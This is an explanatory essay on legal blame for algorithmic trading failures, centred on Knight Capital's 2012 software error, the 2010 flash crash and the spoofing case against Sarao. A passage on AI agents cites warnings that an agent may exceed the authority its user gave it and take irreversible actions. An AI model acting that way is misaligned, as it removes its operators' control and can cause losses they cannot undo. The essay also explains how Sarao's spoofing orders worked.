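# How blame was assigned after algorithmic trading failures, and what it implies for AI agents

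## Who takes part in an automated trade, and what does it mean to be blamed for one?

In algorithmic trading, computer programs buy and sell shares, futures and other financial instruments. A trading algorithm decides the price, size, timing or destination of an order, and no person approves each order before it goes out. Programs have largely replaced floor traders and telephone dealers. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), algorithmic trading firms are a major source of liquidity (a ready supply of orders for others to trade against) in many of the most active markets.

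When a trading program fails, or a trader uses one to cheat, regulators, courts and firms have to decide who is responsible for the result. A program cannot pay a fine or go to prison, so any blame must fall on a person or a company. Even a simple automated trade involves several of each.

### The path of an order

FINRA's *What Happens When You Place an Online Stock Order?* (2025), a guide from the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, follows a customer who buys 25 shares of a listed company through an online account. The order goes first to the customer's broker, whose software usually checks that it complies with the law and the broker's own policies. The broker then has to find somewhere to execute it. If all goes well, the customer receives confirmation of the purchase of 25 shares at $10 each, for a total of $250.

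When a customer presses the button to trade, the order goes to a broker, not directly to the market as many customers assume. The broker chooses where to send it, according to *Executing an Order*, by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading. A program called an order router makes this choice. It may send the order to an exchange or to a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy or sell at publicly quoted prices and may pay the broker for the business. The broker's own firm may also fill the order from its own stock of shares. In every case, the broker has a duty of "best execution", which means seeking the best terms reasonably available. So even at this early step, a company is legally responsible for a choice that software makes.

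The exchange the router picks keeps an order book, an electronic list of orders waiting for a match. A bid is an order to buy at a stated price, and an offer is an order to sell at one. If the highest bid is $9.99 and the lowest offer is $10.00, a customer willing to pay $10.00 trades at once, and that trade is called an execution. A customer who will pay only $9.95 has to wait until the market reaches that price, and even then, as Schwab's *Order routing* notes, the order's priority in the market matters. In the meantime, the customer can cancel the order. Cancelling is ordinary and lawful, since traders change their minds as prices move. In spoofing, by contrast, the trader places an order intending to cancel it before execution, usually to mislead others about supply or demand.

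Professional firms' programs send orders to the exchange more directly, through a fast connection that is either the firm's own or a broker's. The fastest firms do high-frequency trading, which usually means algorithmic trading in which programs place orders within tiny fractions of a second. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* notes that the term has no precise legal definition. At that speed, nobody can read each order before it goes. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, once proposed that traders should assess market conditions before trading near the close. The CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013) records the objection of the exchange operator CME that such an assessment before every order was impractical when liquidity could come and go in milliseconds. People instead exercise judgement earlier, when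 they write the program, test it and set its limits, so an inquiry into blame tends to go back to those decisions.

### Who might answer

The developer writes the trading algorithm. The operator runs it and chooses its settings. In a small business one person may do both, while in a large one a team of programmers may hand the finished program to traders who could not have written it. The firm employs the developers and operators and takes the profit, and its supervisors have a legal duty to oversee those who trade.

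Even inside a firm, it can be hard to tell who held which role. According to Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*, the FCA looked at a sample of trading firms in 2025 and found that some kept inventories of their algorithms without recording who had approval to operate them. That omission matters most after a failure, when people want to know who was responsible. Some compliance teams also knew less than others about how the algorithms worked.

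Brokers and exchanges are gatekeepers because orders must pass through them and they can block an order. In the United States, the market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers with direct market access to keep controls on the orders they send. The law professor Yesha Yadav (2016), in *Failure of Liability in Modern Markets*, called exchanges "the first eyes on trading activity", with the power to discipline traders and halt the market. But exchanges earn fees from the firms they police, and Yadav thought this would make them slow to act against important customers. She proposed making exchanges help cover the losses when the trader who caused them could not pay.

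### Three kinds of failure

A program may malfunction, doing something neither its developer nor its operator intended. The best-known example is the software error that cost the brokerage firm Knight Capital about $460 million in 2012. In a market-wide collapse, each program may follow its instructions correctly, and the damage comes from how the programs react to one another, as in much of the flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. A program may also work as intended but be built to cheat, as in some of the spoofing prosecutions.

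The distinction matters because similar losses can lead investigators to different people. After a malfunction, they look for whoever skipped a test or left out a limit. When a program was built to cheat, they look for whoever wanted the cheating done, and careful testing is no defence. After a collapse, they may find no particular person to blame. The categories can also overlap. For example, US prosecutors later charged a trader whose spoofing, they alleged, had contributed to the flash crash.

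In all three cases a person wrote the rules that the program followed. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) describes conventional trading algorithms as carrying out predefined strategies through rule-based engines. If such a program always gives the same output for the same input, an investigator can rerun it and look for the faulty line. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans and takes actions through other software. Its operator gives it a goal, and it works out the steps "without predefined rules or logic programming", as Greg Ruppert, a senior FINRA executive, puts it in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*. He warns that an agent may exceed the authority its user meant to give it, and that its many steps of reasoning can be hard to trace afterwards. The contrast is not absolute, since some trading algorithms also rely on prediction and make errors that nobody expected.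 For now, *AI Agents in Financial Markets* expects most institutions to use agents for jobs such as preparing orders, and not to let them start large-scale trading by themselves. Blame depends mostly on whether the operator could have foreseen the harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) accepts that agents can act in ways their operators did not foresee. But it argues that operators ought to know this kind of harm can happen, even if they could not predict the particular act, because published incidents describe agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions.

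### What blame consists of

Being "held responsible" for a trade can mean several things of very different severity. Prosecutors can seek a criminal conviction, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and may lead to prison. Regulators can bring civil cases. *SEC Commissioner Speaks on Using Enforcement Actions to Set Regulatory Policy* (2023), a lecture by SEC commissioner Mark Uyeda published by Columbia Law School, lists the remedies the SEC can seek as injunctions, disgorgement (the surrender of improper gains), bars from the industry and civil penalties. People who lost money may sue for damages. Exchanges and professional bodies can fine, suspend or expel their members. Quite often nobody does any of this, and the firm whose program bought at a foolish price keeps what it bought and bears the loss.

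The same conduct can bring more than one of these consequences. Yadav noted that the SEC's Rule 10b-5, the general prohibition on fraud in US securities trading, supports both civil and criminal liability. The rule does not cover mere carelessness, so liability under it depends heavily on what the accused person was thinking.

### States of mind

Some rules require no guilty state of mind: the act alone is the breach, and lawyers call this strict liability. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. One common formula, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) cites while noting that scholars dispute it, finds negligence where

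P × L > B

Here P is the probability of harm, L is the size of the loss and B is usually the burden of the precaution that would have prevented the harm. If leaving out a limit on order size creates a 1 per cent chance of a $50 million loss, the expected loss is $500,000, and a firm that refused to spend $100,000 on the limit was negligent. The arithmetic is easy, but the parties will dispute the numbers. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out that AI developers may claim benefits large enough to make even large risks look small, and that the harm an autonomous agent does may be hard to predict.

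Recklessness is worse than negligence. The CFTC, following earlier court decisions, defines it as conduct that falls so far below ordinary care that it is very difficult to believe the person was unaware of what they were doing. Knowledge means actual awareness of the relevant facts, and it is central to aiding and abetting, which means knowingly helping someone else commit an offence. Intent means the person acted in order to bring about the result. Many fraud and manipulation laws require a guilty state of mind, such as intent or recklessness, which lawyers call scienter.

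A single provision of US law, section 4c(a)(5) of the Commodity Exchange Act, shows how much turns on these differences. It prohibits three practices on futures and swaps markets, and the CFTC reads a different mental requirement into each:

- Buying above the lowest available offer, or selling below the highest available bid, needs no guilty state of mind, because Congress did not write one in. The CFTC added that it did not intend to pursue a person who did this once, purely by accident. The prohibition also does not apply where an algorithm automatically matches orders at the best price.
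- Disrupting orderly trading in the closing period, when the market sets its settlement price, requires at least recklessness. Accident and negligence are not enough.
- Spoofing requires an intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution, and recklessness is not enough. The CFTC does not have to show a further intent to manipulate the price.

Suppose a badly tested program places thousands of orders and then cancels them all because of a bug. However careless the testing was, this is not spoofing if nobody intended to cancel the orders when the program placed them. It may still look just like spoofing from outside. If the same bug makes the program buy above the lowest offer, its operator may have broken the law even if nobody was at fault.

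Yadav argued that none of the usual liability standards suits algorithmic markets. Under a negligence standard, traders may take reasonable risks, keep the profits and leave others to bear part of the losses when a small error spreads. Strict liability would make traders pay for every error, but predictive programs err so often that breaches would be everywhere and punishment would become arbitrary. The harm could also exceed what any one trader could pay. Requiring intent or recklessness excuses very large mistakes as long as nobody meant to deceive. This criticism is strong if liability depends only on the harmful trade. It is weaker against rules that punish a firm for lacking proper controls, because a regulator can check whether controls exist before any harm occurs and does not need to establish what anyone was thinking at the time of the trade.

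Firms can also be liable for wrongs they did not commit. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful and did not know about them. Failure to supervise is different, because the breach there is the firm's own inadequate oversight. The wider principle comes from the law of agency, in which a principal answers for the acts of a legal agent, a person who acts on the principal's behalf. *The Agent Economy* (2026) asks who the principal of an autonomous AI agent would be. A more basic problem, which also applies to ordinary trading algorithms, is that software is not a legal person and cannot itself commit a wrong, so an employer is not vicariously liable unless a human committed one.

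### How much a settled order proves

Knight Capital's case, like many others involving trading algorithms, ended in a settled order rather than a judgment. In a settled order, a regulator sets out its findings and the accused accepts a penalty, often without admitting or denying the findings. Settling spares the accused the expense and uncertainty of a trial. The regulator gets a quick result but gives up the chance to have its facts and its reading of the law confirmed in a contested case, as the SEC acknowledged in its *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026).

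This limits how much the result can guide later cases. In *Arizona v. California* (2000), a dispute over water rights, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a settlement normally bars the same parties from bringing the same claim again, but does not settle the underlying issues for later cases, because nobody litigated them. Uyeda noted in the Columbia Law School lecture that enforcement staff negotiate the wording of an order with the defendants and their lawyers, and that it may be hard to tell how an order limited to one set of facts would apply to another.

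An insider-trading case that involved no algorithm shows how much a settled finding can differ from a contested one. In 2014 the SEC accused Gregory Bolan, an analyst at Wells Fargo, of tipping off Joseph Ruggieri, a trader there, about six forthcoming changes to share ratings. It alleged that both men had acted with scienter. Bolan settled on the eve of the hearing and paid a $75,000 penalty. His order contained a milder finding, that he "knew or should have known" what he was doing, and gave one example of a tip, about the company Parexel. Ruggieri fought the case. The administrative law judge concluded that Bolan had not tipped him about Parexel, and dismissed the charges because the SEC's staff had not proved that Bolan gained a personal benefit from the other tips. The commissioners split evenly on review, so the judge's decision had no effect, and the SEC then dismissed the case against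 Ruggieri without ruling on the merits. Bolan then asked the SEC to cancel his settlement. The SEC refused in its *Order Denying Motion to Vacate Settled Order* (2019), because the judge's decision had never become final and did not apply to Bolan anyway, and because a person who settles gives up the chance of a better outcome.

Settled orders still have practical force. They show how a regulator reads its own rules, and private plaintiffs often use them as a guide when drafting claims, as the National Law Review has noted. But the accused can now dispute them publicly. From 1972 until May 2026, the SEC settled only with parties who promised not to publicly deny its allegations. The CFTC dropped its similar policy in June, explaining in the Federal Register's *Rescission of Policy Relating to the Acceptance of Settlements* (2026) that the public generally understands that people settle for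 pragmatic reasons. Neither regulator will enforce past promises, so a firm that settled a trading case ten years ago can now say publicly that the findings were wrong without either regulator reopening the case.

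## Who answered for Knight Capital's $460 million software error?

Knight Capital was a broker and market maker in Jersey City that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. For 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, its software bought and sold shares that no customer had asked for. The firm lost more than $460 million closing out the resulting positions.

Only the firm answered to the regulator. Knight settled with the SEC in October 2013 without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which records the settlement, is the fullest public account of what went wrong inside Knight.

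### From 212 orders to four million trades

Knight's order router, SMARS, received customers' orders, which Knight called "parent" orders, from other parts of the firm's system. It filled each one by sending one or more smaller "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues.

An older feature of the router, called Power Peg, also sent out child orders. It relied on a counter that added up the shares already traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where the right instruction could still start it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. The move disabled the counter within Power Peg. Knight didn't retest Power Peg, so it didn't discover that the feature would now keep sending orders indefinitely.

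The fault did no harm for seven years. Then the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) set up a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new router code so its customers could take part. The programme began on 1 August 2012, only a month after it was approved (Gandel, 2012, *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes*). The SEC did not find that haste caused the mistake.

Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg and reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Once the old code was gone, a "yes" would start the new function instead. Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July, but a technician did not copy it to one of the router's eight servers, where a "yes" still started Power Peg.

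From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent e-mails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight's staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. The e-mails came from a separate batch of pre-market orders, but the same installation mistake had caused them. Knight had not designed such messages as alerts, its staff generally did not review them when they arrived, and nobody acted on this warning.

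After the market opened, the eighth server processed 212 parent orders from customers and kept sending child orders long after the parent orders were complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were complete, but that information never reached the router. The server's orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 19,000 trades for each parent order. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and had sold short, meaning sold without owning, about $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during those 45 minutes and the price moved by more than 10 per cent.

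Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market, and one attempted repair made the problem worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers also still contained Power Peg, so incoming orders then started it there too.

### What the market access rule requires

The SEC adopted the market access rule in November 2010, and most brokers had to comply from July 2011. The rule requires brokers to control the risks of their market access so that they don't endanger their own finances, other traders, the integrity of trading or the stability of the financial system. It covers both the orders a broker sends for customers and the trades it makes with its own money. Knight was therefore responsible for protecting the market from the software it ran.

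The rule requires a broker to establish, document and maintain controls and supervisory procedures that are "reasonably designed" to manage these risks. Among other things, the broker must be able to prevent orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that are erroneous because of their price or size or because they duplicate others. It must review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls and procedures comply with the rule. The SEC included the certification to make senior management responsible for them.

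According to the law firm WilmerHale's client note *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, exchanges had already disciplined two firms under Rule 15c3-5, but the SEC had not yet brought a case. The SEC also had not issued formal guidance on what "reasonably designed" meant, so the Knight order was the first detailed indication of how it interpreted the phrase.

### What the SEC found missing

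The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule in six ways:

- Knight had no adequate check at the last point before orders reached the market. Other parts of its system screened orders for errors earlier on, but no control compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. A cap on order prices did not apply to the 212 orders, because Knight had received them before the market opened.
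- No automatic stop enforced the firm's financial limits. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a position limit of $2 million, but going over the limit did not block further orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen. The screen did not show the limits or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.
- Knight lacked procedures for installing new code, for dealing with retired code and for responding to an emergency. It did not require a second technician to review the installation. The SEC thought that "a simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server and averted the whole event, and that a retest in 2005 could have revealed the disabled counter. It also thought Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.
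- Knight's written description of its controls was incomplete and partly inaccurate. The firm did not add one of its market-making desks until July 2012, nearly a year after the description was due.
- Its reviews were inadequate. They mostly confirmed that existing controls worked and did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 another desk had mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that desk's system without asking whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.
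- The chief executive's annual certificate was defective.

In March 2012 Thomas Joyce, who had run Knight since 2002, certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls and procedures did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error, that Joyce had not noticed it and that he believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates with a similar error and also believed that Knight complied. If Joyce had used the correct wording, however, the certificate would have been untrue. The requirement gave the SEC a named person who had vouched for the controls, but it did not ensure that he knew whether they worked.

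The SEC also found that Knight had broken two rules on short selling. The router marked short sales as ordinary ones, and Knight had not arranged to borrow the shares it was selling. These were breaches even though nobody at Knight had intended the sales.

### Why nobody's intent mattered

Knight's breaches of the market access rule all concerned controls, reviews or documents that it should have had, so the SEC did not need to prove that anyone wanted the erroneous trades or knew they were coming. The SEC dated the violation from 14 July 2011, when brokers first had to comply, over a year before Knight lost any money through the router. *Knight Capital Agrees to $12 Million Settlement for 2012 Errors* (2015), a reposted Bloomberg report, quotes Daniel Hawke, who headed the SEC's market abuse unit. Hawke distinguished a "glitch that is inevitable" in many systems from a failure to adopt reasonable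 controls, and put Knight's case in the second category.

The SEC concluded that Knight "willfully" violated the rules. A footnote to the order explains that in US securities law, this means only that whoever has the duty "knows what he is doing", not that they know they are breaking a rule. Knight met this standard because it knew it was trading with the controls it had.

The standard is close to negligence, and the missing review looks bad by that standard. If a second technician's check cost $400, it would be worth making even if it reduced the chance of a $460 million loss by only one in a million. Nobody at Knight had that loss figure in July 2012, but this makes the lack of an automatic stop a more serious failing than the lack of a review, because without a stop nobody could say how large the loss from an error might be.

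John Allspaw, a software engineer who studies accidents, objected to this way of judging the firm. In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), he argued that the outcome determines whether controls are called "appropriate" or "reasonably designed": "Had an accident? It was not appropriate control." Knight's engineers presumably thought their design was reasonable, or they would have changed it. He also asked whether the 97 e-mails would look so damning if there had been one, or 10,000. A commenter named JC replied that the SEC had prescribed the necessary controls years in advance, and that Knight had still connected a router to the market without them.

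Allspaw is right that the importance of the e-mails is much easier to see afterwards, and that the SEC acted only after a disaster. But JC has the better argument on the main breaches. The rule specifically required controls that would stop orders exceeding a capital limit, and Knight had none for the firm as a whole. Knight also knew about precautions that it had not applied to the router. One of its trading groups had automatic shutdowns for some strategies when losses passed a limit, and other groups had written procedures for installing code.

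### Who was charged, and what the firm had to do

The SEC charged only the company, Knight Capital Americas LLC. It did not charge the technician who missed the eighth server, the developers who moved the counter and reused the flag, the staff who received the e-mails, the managers who watched the positions grow, the compliance department or Joyce. The order does not name the technician. Allspaw wondered whether Knight had fired the technician but had no way of finding out.

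The SEC censured Knight, ordered it not to break the same rules again and imposed a $12 million penalty, about 2.6 per cent of what the error had already cost the firm. The penalty can have added little deterrent for Knight, but it mattered more to brokers that had similar gaps in their controls and had not yet had an accident. The money went to the US Treasury, not to anyone who had traded at a distorted price.

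The settlement also required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review how it developed and installed software, how its routers and capital limits operated, and how staff responded to emergencies. Knight had to adopt the consultant's recommendations or propose alternatives, and if they could not agree, the consultant's view prevailed. Knight could not dismiss the consultant without the SEC staff's approval, and the consultant could not take other work from Knight for two years after the engagement ended. Within about six months of certifying the changes, the consultant had to check how they were working.

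The firm had made some of these changes by the time it settled. It told clients that it now had a risk centre staffed around the clock and automated controls that would shut down trading at set thresholds.

### Who bore the loss

Knight could have escaped much of the loss if the exchanges had cancelled its trades. The NYSE identified irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. Most of the affected companies were little known. Shares in one small firm, Wizzard Software, rose to $14.76 after closing at $3.50 the day before.

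Over the following weekend Knight asked the SEC for an exemption that would have let it buy back fewer of the mistaken trades. The SEC refused. "This was an error, by any definition this was an error," Joyce said on television, adding that he would have liked more flexibility, according to the Lincoln Daily News (2012). Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, disagreed. In a statement excerpted in CMS's *SEC* (2012), she said that clear rules on which trades exchanges could cancel, introduced after the flash crash, had given the market certainty.

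Knight therefore had to honour most of the trades. Popper (2012) explained in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* that Knight's buying had pushed up the price of many stocks, which it then had to sell for less. (The $440 million was Knight's first estimate.) Much of what Knight lost must have gone to the traders on the other side of those deals. Knight said none of its customers had lost money. The SEC found that the price movements had hurt some other traders and benefited others.

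Knight's shareholders bore most of the cost. The share price fell 32 per cent on the day of the error and 63 per cent the next day, to $2.58. On 6 August a group of financial firms, including Jefferies, Blackstone and the trading firm Getco, put in $400 million to keep Knight alive. In return they received preferred shares that they could convert into about 267 million ordinary shares, at roughly $1.50 each. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-Q Quarterly Report* (2012) gives the number of ordinary shares at that date as 97.8 million, so the rescuers could take about 73 per cent of the company:

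267 ÷ (267 + 97.8) ≈ 0.73

A company normally needs shareholder approval to sell such a large stake in itself. The NYSE waived the vote because Knight said its survival was at risk. Knight and Getco merged in July 2013 to form KCG Holdings.

Some shareholders sued Knight and several of its senior executives in October 2012, alleging that the firm had misled investors by claiming, for example, that it "carefully manages its risk". *KCG Pays $13M To End Investors' Suit Over $460M 'Glitch'* (Lipkin, 2015) reports that the investors claimed Knight knew its controls were deficient. Their case was therefore harder to make than the SEC's. The parties settled for $13 million before the judge ruled on whether the case could go ahead, and the court gave final approval in July 2015. *Knight Capital Group, Inc*, a summary by the shareholders' lawyers at Saxena White, puts the fall in Knight's market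 value at over $750 million, so the settlement recovered less than 2 per cent of it.

Both the penalty and the shareholder settlement came after the merger. Insofar as the company itself paid them, part of the cost fell on people who had not owned Knight when it lacked proper controls.

### What happened to the executives

Joyce kept his job after the failure. He told Reuters that the new investors supported him and his management team, according to Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue* (2012). But Knight reorganised the executives below him. Steven Sadoff, who was responsible for operations and technology, moved to a role developing other parts of the business, as WatersTechnology's *Knight Capital Moves Ahead with C-Level Shakeup* reported. The firm put all financial, operational and technology risk under one executive and created the post of chief risk officer.

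Joyce resigned as executive chairman of KCG on 3 July 2013, two days after the merger and three months before the SEC published its order. His resignation letter presented the departure as his own decision. In February 2014, a trade publication gave him a lifetime achievement award. The accompanying profile, *Lifetime Achievement* (Flanagan, 2014), called him "ultimately accountable" for Knight's near-collapse but praised his response to it.

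### Should individuals have answered too?

An objection to this outcome is that penalising the firm lets off the people who ran it. A manager who decides not to spend money on controls may benefit from the higher profits, while shareholders pay the penalty if something goes wrong. If executives expect the firm to pay, they have less reason to find out whether the controls work. The chief executive's certificate was supposed to give them that reason, but the SEC penalised only the company for the defective certificate.

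It is hard to blame the loss on one person. The technician's omission would have been harmless if someone had deleted Power Peg in 2003 or retested it in 2005, or if the developers had chosen a new flag. Even with all those mistakes, an automatic stop would have kept the loss much smaller. Punishing the technician would have fixed none of these problems, and the next person to install code would still have worked without a second check.

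Some experimental evidence suggests that people are too quick to blame whoever made the last mistake. In *Choosing remedies after accidents*, Morris, Moore and Sim found that many participants who first came up with an "if only" thought about an accident then chose a remedy aimed at human error, even in a setting where such remedies did not otherwise appeal to people. The SEC's order also contains "if only" reasoning, but mainly about missing procedures.

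Some critics think that penalising the firm was also a mistake. In *Preventing Crashes*, Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman argued that enforcement is a better response to dishonest trading than to accidents in complex systems. They wrote that firms respond to a penalty by attending to the details of the enforcement order instead of thinking about safety more broadly. They recommended copying aviation, where staff can avoid sanctions by reporting their own unintentional violations, and an independent body investigates accidents without punishing anyone. But Knight did not need a penalty to draw a narrow lesson from its $7.5 million loss in 2011. Shared reports of such errors might have helped other firms, but someone would still have had to make Knight install the missing controls.

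The critics are more persuasive about the 45 minutes themselves. Allspaw pointed out that removing newly installed code is a common response to a fault, and it is easy to condemn here only because it failed. Stopping everything can bring criticism too. Allspaw (2019) recalled that the New York Times ran an opinion piece mocking the NYSE when it halted trading for about three hours in July 2015 because of a technical fault. Engineers who may be blamed whether they stop or carry on need to know in advance when they are allowed to disconnect, and Knight's management failed to tell its engineers this.

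So the way the work was organised is a much better defence for the technician than for the managers. Somebody at Knight had the authority to require a second review, or to connect the $2 million limit to an automatic stop. Regulators have charged supervisors personally for such failures in other cases. In the Knight order, the SEC did not identify who had that authority or whether anyone had asked for the money to make the changes, so its findings do not establish whether any manager was personally at fault.

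## Who was to blame for the flash crash of 2010?

Knight's error began on one server at one firm, so investigators knew whose conduct to examine. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 had no such obvious starting point. That afternoon the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell about 1,000 points, and most shares recovered within about twenty minutes. Regulators' staff traced the collapse to one very large sale of futures, which apparently broke no rule. Nearly five years later, the US government charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. Sarao admitted spoofing, but his orders may have had little to do with the crash.

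### How prices fell

CFTC and SEC staff published the final report of their joint investigation on 30 September 2010 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's account at length.

Investors were already nervous that day about the debt crisis in Europe. Prices were moving sharply, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 share index, and it trades only on CME's exchange in Chicago. The group was hedging shares it owned, because gains on the futures would offset part of its losses if share prices fell. The sale was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position so far that year.

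The first buyers included high-frequency traders, other short-term dealers and arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between related markets. The arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which carried the selling into the stock market. By 2:45 the fund group had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28, the buy orders left in the book totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. CME's system then automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, though traders could still enter and cancel orders. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to rise.

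Many individual shares went on falling. Small investors had left stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell once the price drops to a set level, and there were now few buyers for those shares. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016), a separate study with the same main title, reports that shares in the consulting firm Accenture went from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40.

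### A program that followed volume

The fund group sold through an execution algorithm, a program that breaks a large order into small ones. The algorithm was set to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded market-wide in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

Such a target normally helps to disguise a large order, because the program sells more when the market is busy and less when it is quiet. But trading can be heavy even when few people want to buy and hold. If fast traders pass the same contract among themselves five times, those trades add five to the volume, and the program counts them like any others.

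Suppose investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute among themselves, and each contract the program sells changes hands ten times within the minute, including the program's own sale. The program starts by selling 9 per cent of 10,000, or 900. These contracts add 9,000 to the volume, which rises to 19,000, so in the next minute the program sells 9 per cent of 19,000, or 1,710.

| Minute | Contracts traded in the previous minute | Contracts the program sells |
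|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 900 |
| 2 | 19,000 | 1,710 |
| 3 | 27,100 | 2,439 |
| 4 | 34,390 | 3,095 |

By the fourth minute the program is selling more than three times as fast as at the start, though investors are trading no more than before. In this example its sales would eventually level off at 9,000 contracts a minute. If each contract changed hands more than about eleven times (1 ÷ 0.09), the program would sell faster and faster until it had nothing left.

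The real market was messier, but the order did go through very quickly. Average volume on the three previous days was about 2.4 million contracts, or some 5,900 a minute, according to slides from an early version of Kirilenko's study, also titled *The Flash Crash*. At that pace the program would have needed well over two hours. On 6 May, when trading was heavy all day, it finished in about twenty minutes.

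The short-term dealers could not have absorbed the 75,000-contract order. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the dealers' combined net holdings did not exceed 6,000 contracts on any of the four days studied. Other buyers therefore had to take most of the contracts, but the program did not wait for them to appear.

### Was the seller at fault?

The staff report did not name the fund group, but CNNMoney reported that the press had widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Overland Park, Kansas. The firm had said in May that it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the E-mini that day, and that it had not intended to disrupt the market. Neither the SEC nor the CFTC appears to have sanctioned it over the sale.

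CME Group (2010) defended the seller the day after the staff report came out. It argued that the orders were a genuine hedge for a $75 billion portfolio and were "both legitimate and consistent with market practices". They made up 1.3 per cent of the day's volume in the E-mini. The seller accounted for less than 5 per cent of sales in the worst three and a half minutes, and it sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising again.

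These figures are less reassuring than they look, because when the worst minutes began the program had already been selling for more than nine minutes to dealers who could hold very little. The program also based its selling rate on the previous minute's trading volume, so its share of sales would drop below 9 per cent whenever trading sped up. CME had a stake in the matter because it ran the market, and it claimed in the same statement that the market had "functioned properly".

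Analysts disagreed about how aggressively the program sold. According to a survey of the research by Kirilenko and colleagues, the data firm Nanex argued that the seller never submitted orders that would trade immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen, who had data from the seller, Waddell & Reed, found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which trade at once at whatever price is available.

The seller could be called negligent for not setting a minimum price, since setting one takes almost no effort and without one the program would keep selling into a market with hardly any buyers. But a minimum price has a drawback for someone who is hedging: it stops the program when prices fall, which is when the seller most needs the protection. The seller also couldn't see how little the other traders were prepared to hold. In *The Telltale Trade*, a comment in the trade press, Rob Daly thought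 the trade was merely badly timed and "could have happened to anyone", but he doubted the wisdom of using a "fire-and-forget algorithm" for so large an order.

Regulators had no obvious rule to use against the seller. The market access rule came six months after the crash and covers securities, not futures. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit".

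### The case against Sarao

British police arrested Sarao on 21 April 2015 at the request of the US Department of Justice. Reuters journalists Miedema and Lynch reported in *U.K. speed trader arrested over role in 2010 'flash crash'* that US regulators were alleging for the first time that market manipulation had played a role in the crash.

Sarao traded the E-mini in enormous quantities, and he had programmers adapt ordinary trading software to place orders he did not want filled. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) describes how the program worked on 4 May 2010, two days before the crash. It placed four orders to sell 600 contracts each, the nearest of them three ticks above the best offer. (A tick is the smallest price step in the E-mini and is worth $12.50 a contract.) Other traders could see the orders, which made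 it look as though many people wanted to sell. Whenever the market price moved, the program changed the price of the orders to keep them out of reach, and it did this 152 times for each order. Sarao cancelled them all after twelve minutes, before any of the contracts had traded.

He ran this cycle 31 times that day. While the false orders were in the book, he also placed genuine orders, typically selling and then buying back at a slightly lower price. He bought and sold 65,015 contracts and made $876,823.

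CME noticed Sarao long before the government did. In his affidavit in *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Gregory LaBerta (2015) recounts that CME contacted Sarao in March 2009 about orders he was entering and cancelling before the market opened. A year later CME told his broker that other traders had tried to trade with his orders 1,613 times in five minutes, only to find them gone. The broker's compliance staff could see that he was using an automated program. Sarao apologised and claimed he had been showing a friend what high-frequency traders did all day. CME also sent him a letter, dated 6 May 2010, the day of the crash, reminding him that it expected people to enter orders in good faith. Sarao told his broker that he had called CME "and told em to kiss my ass", and he kept trading for almost five more years.

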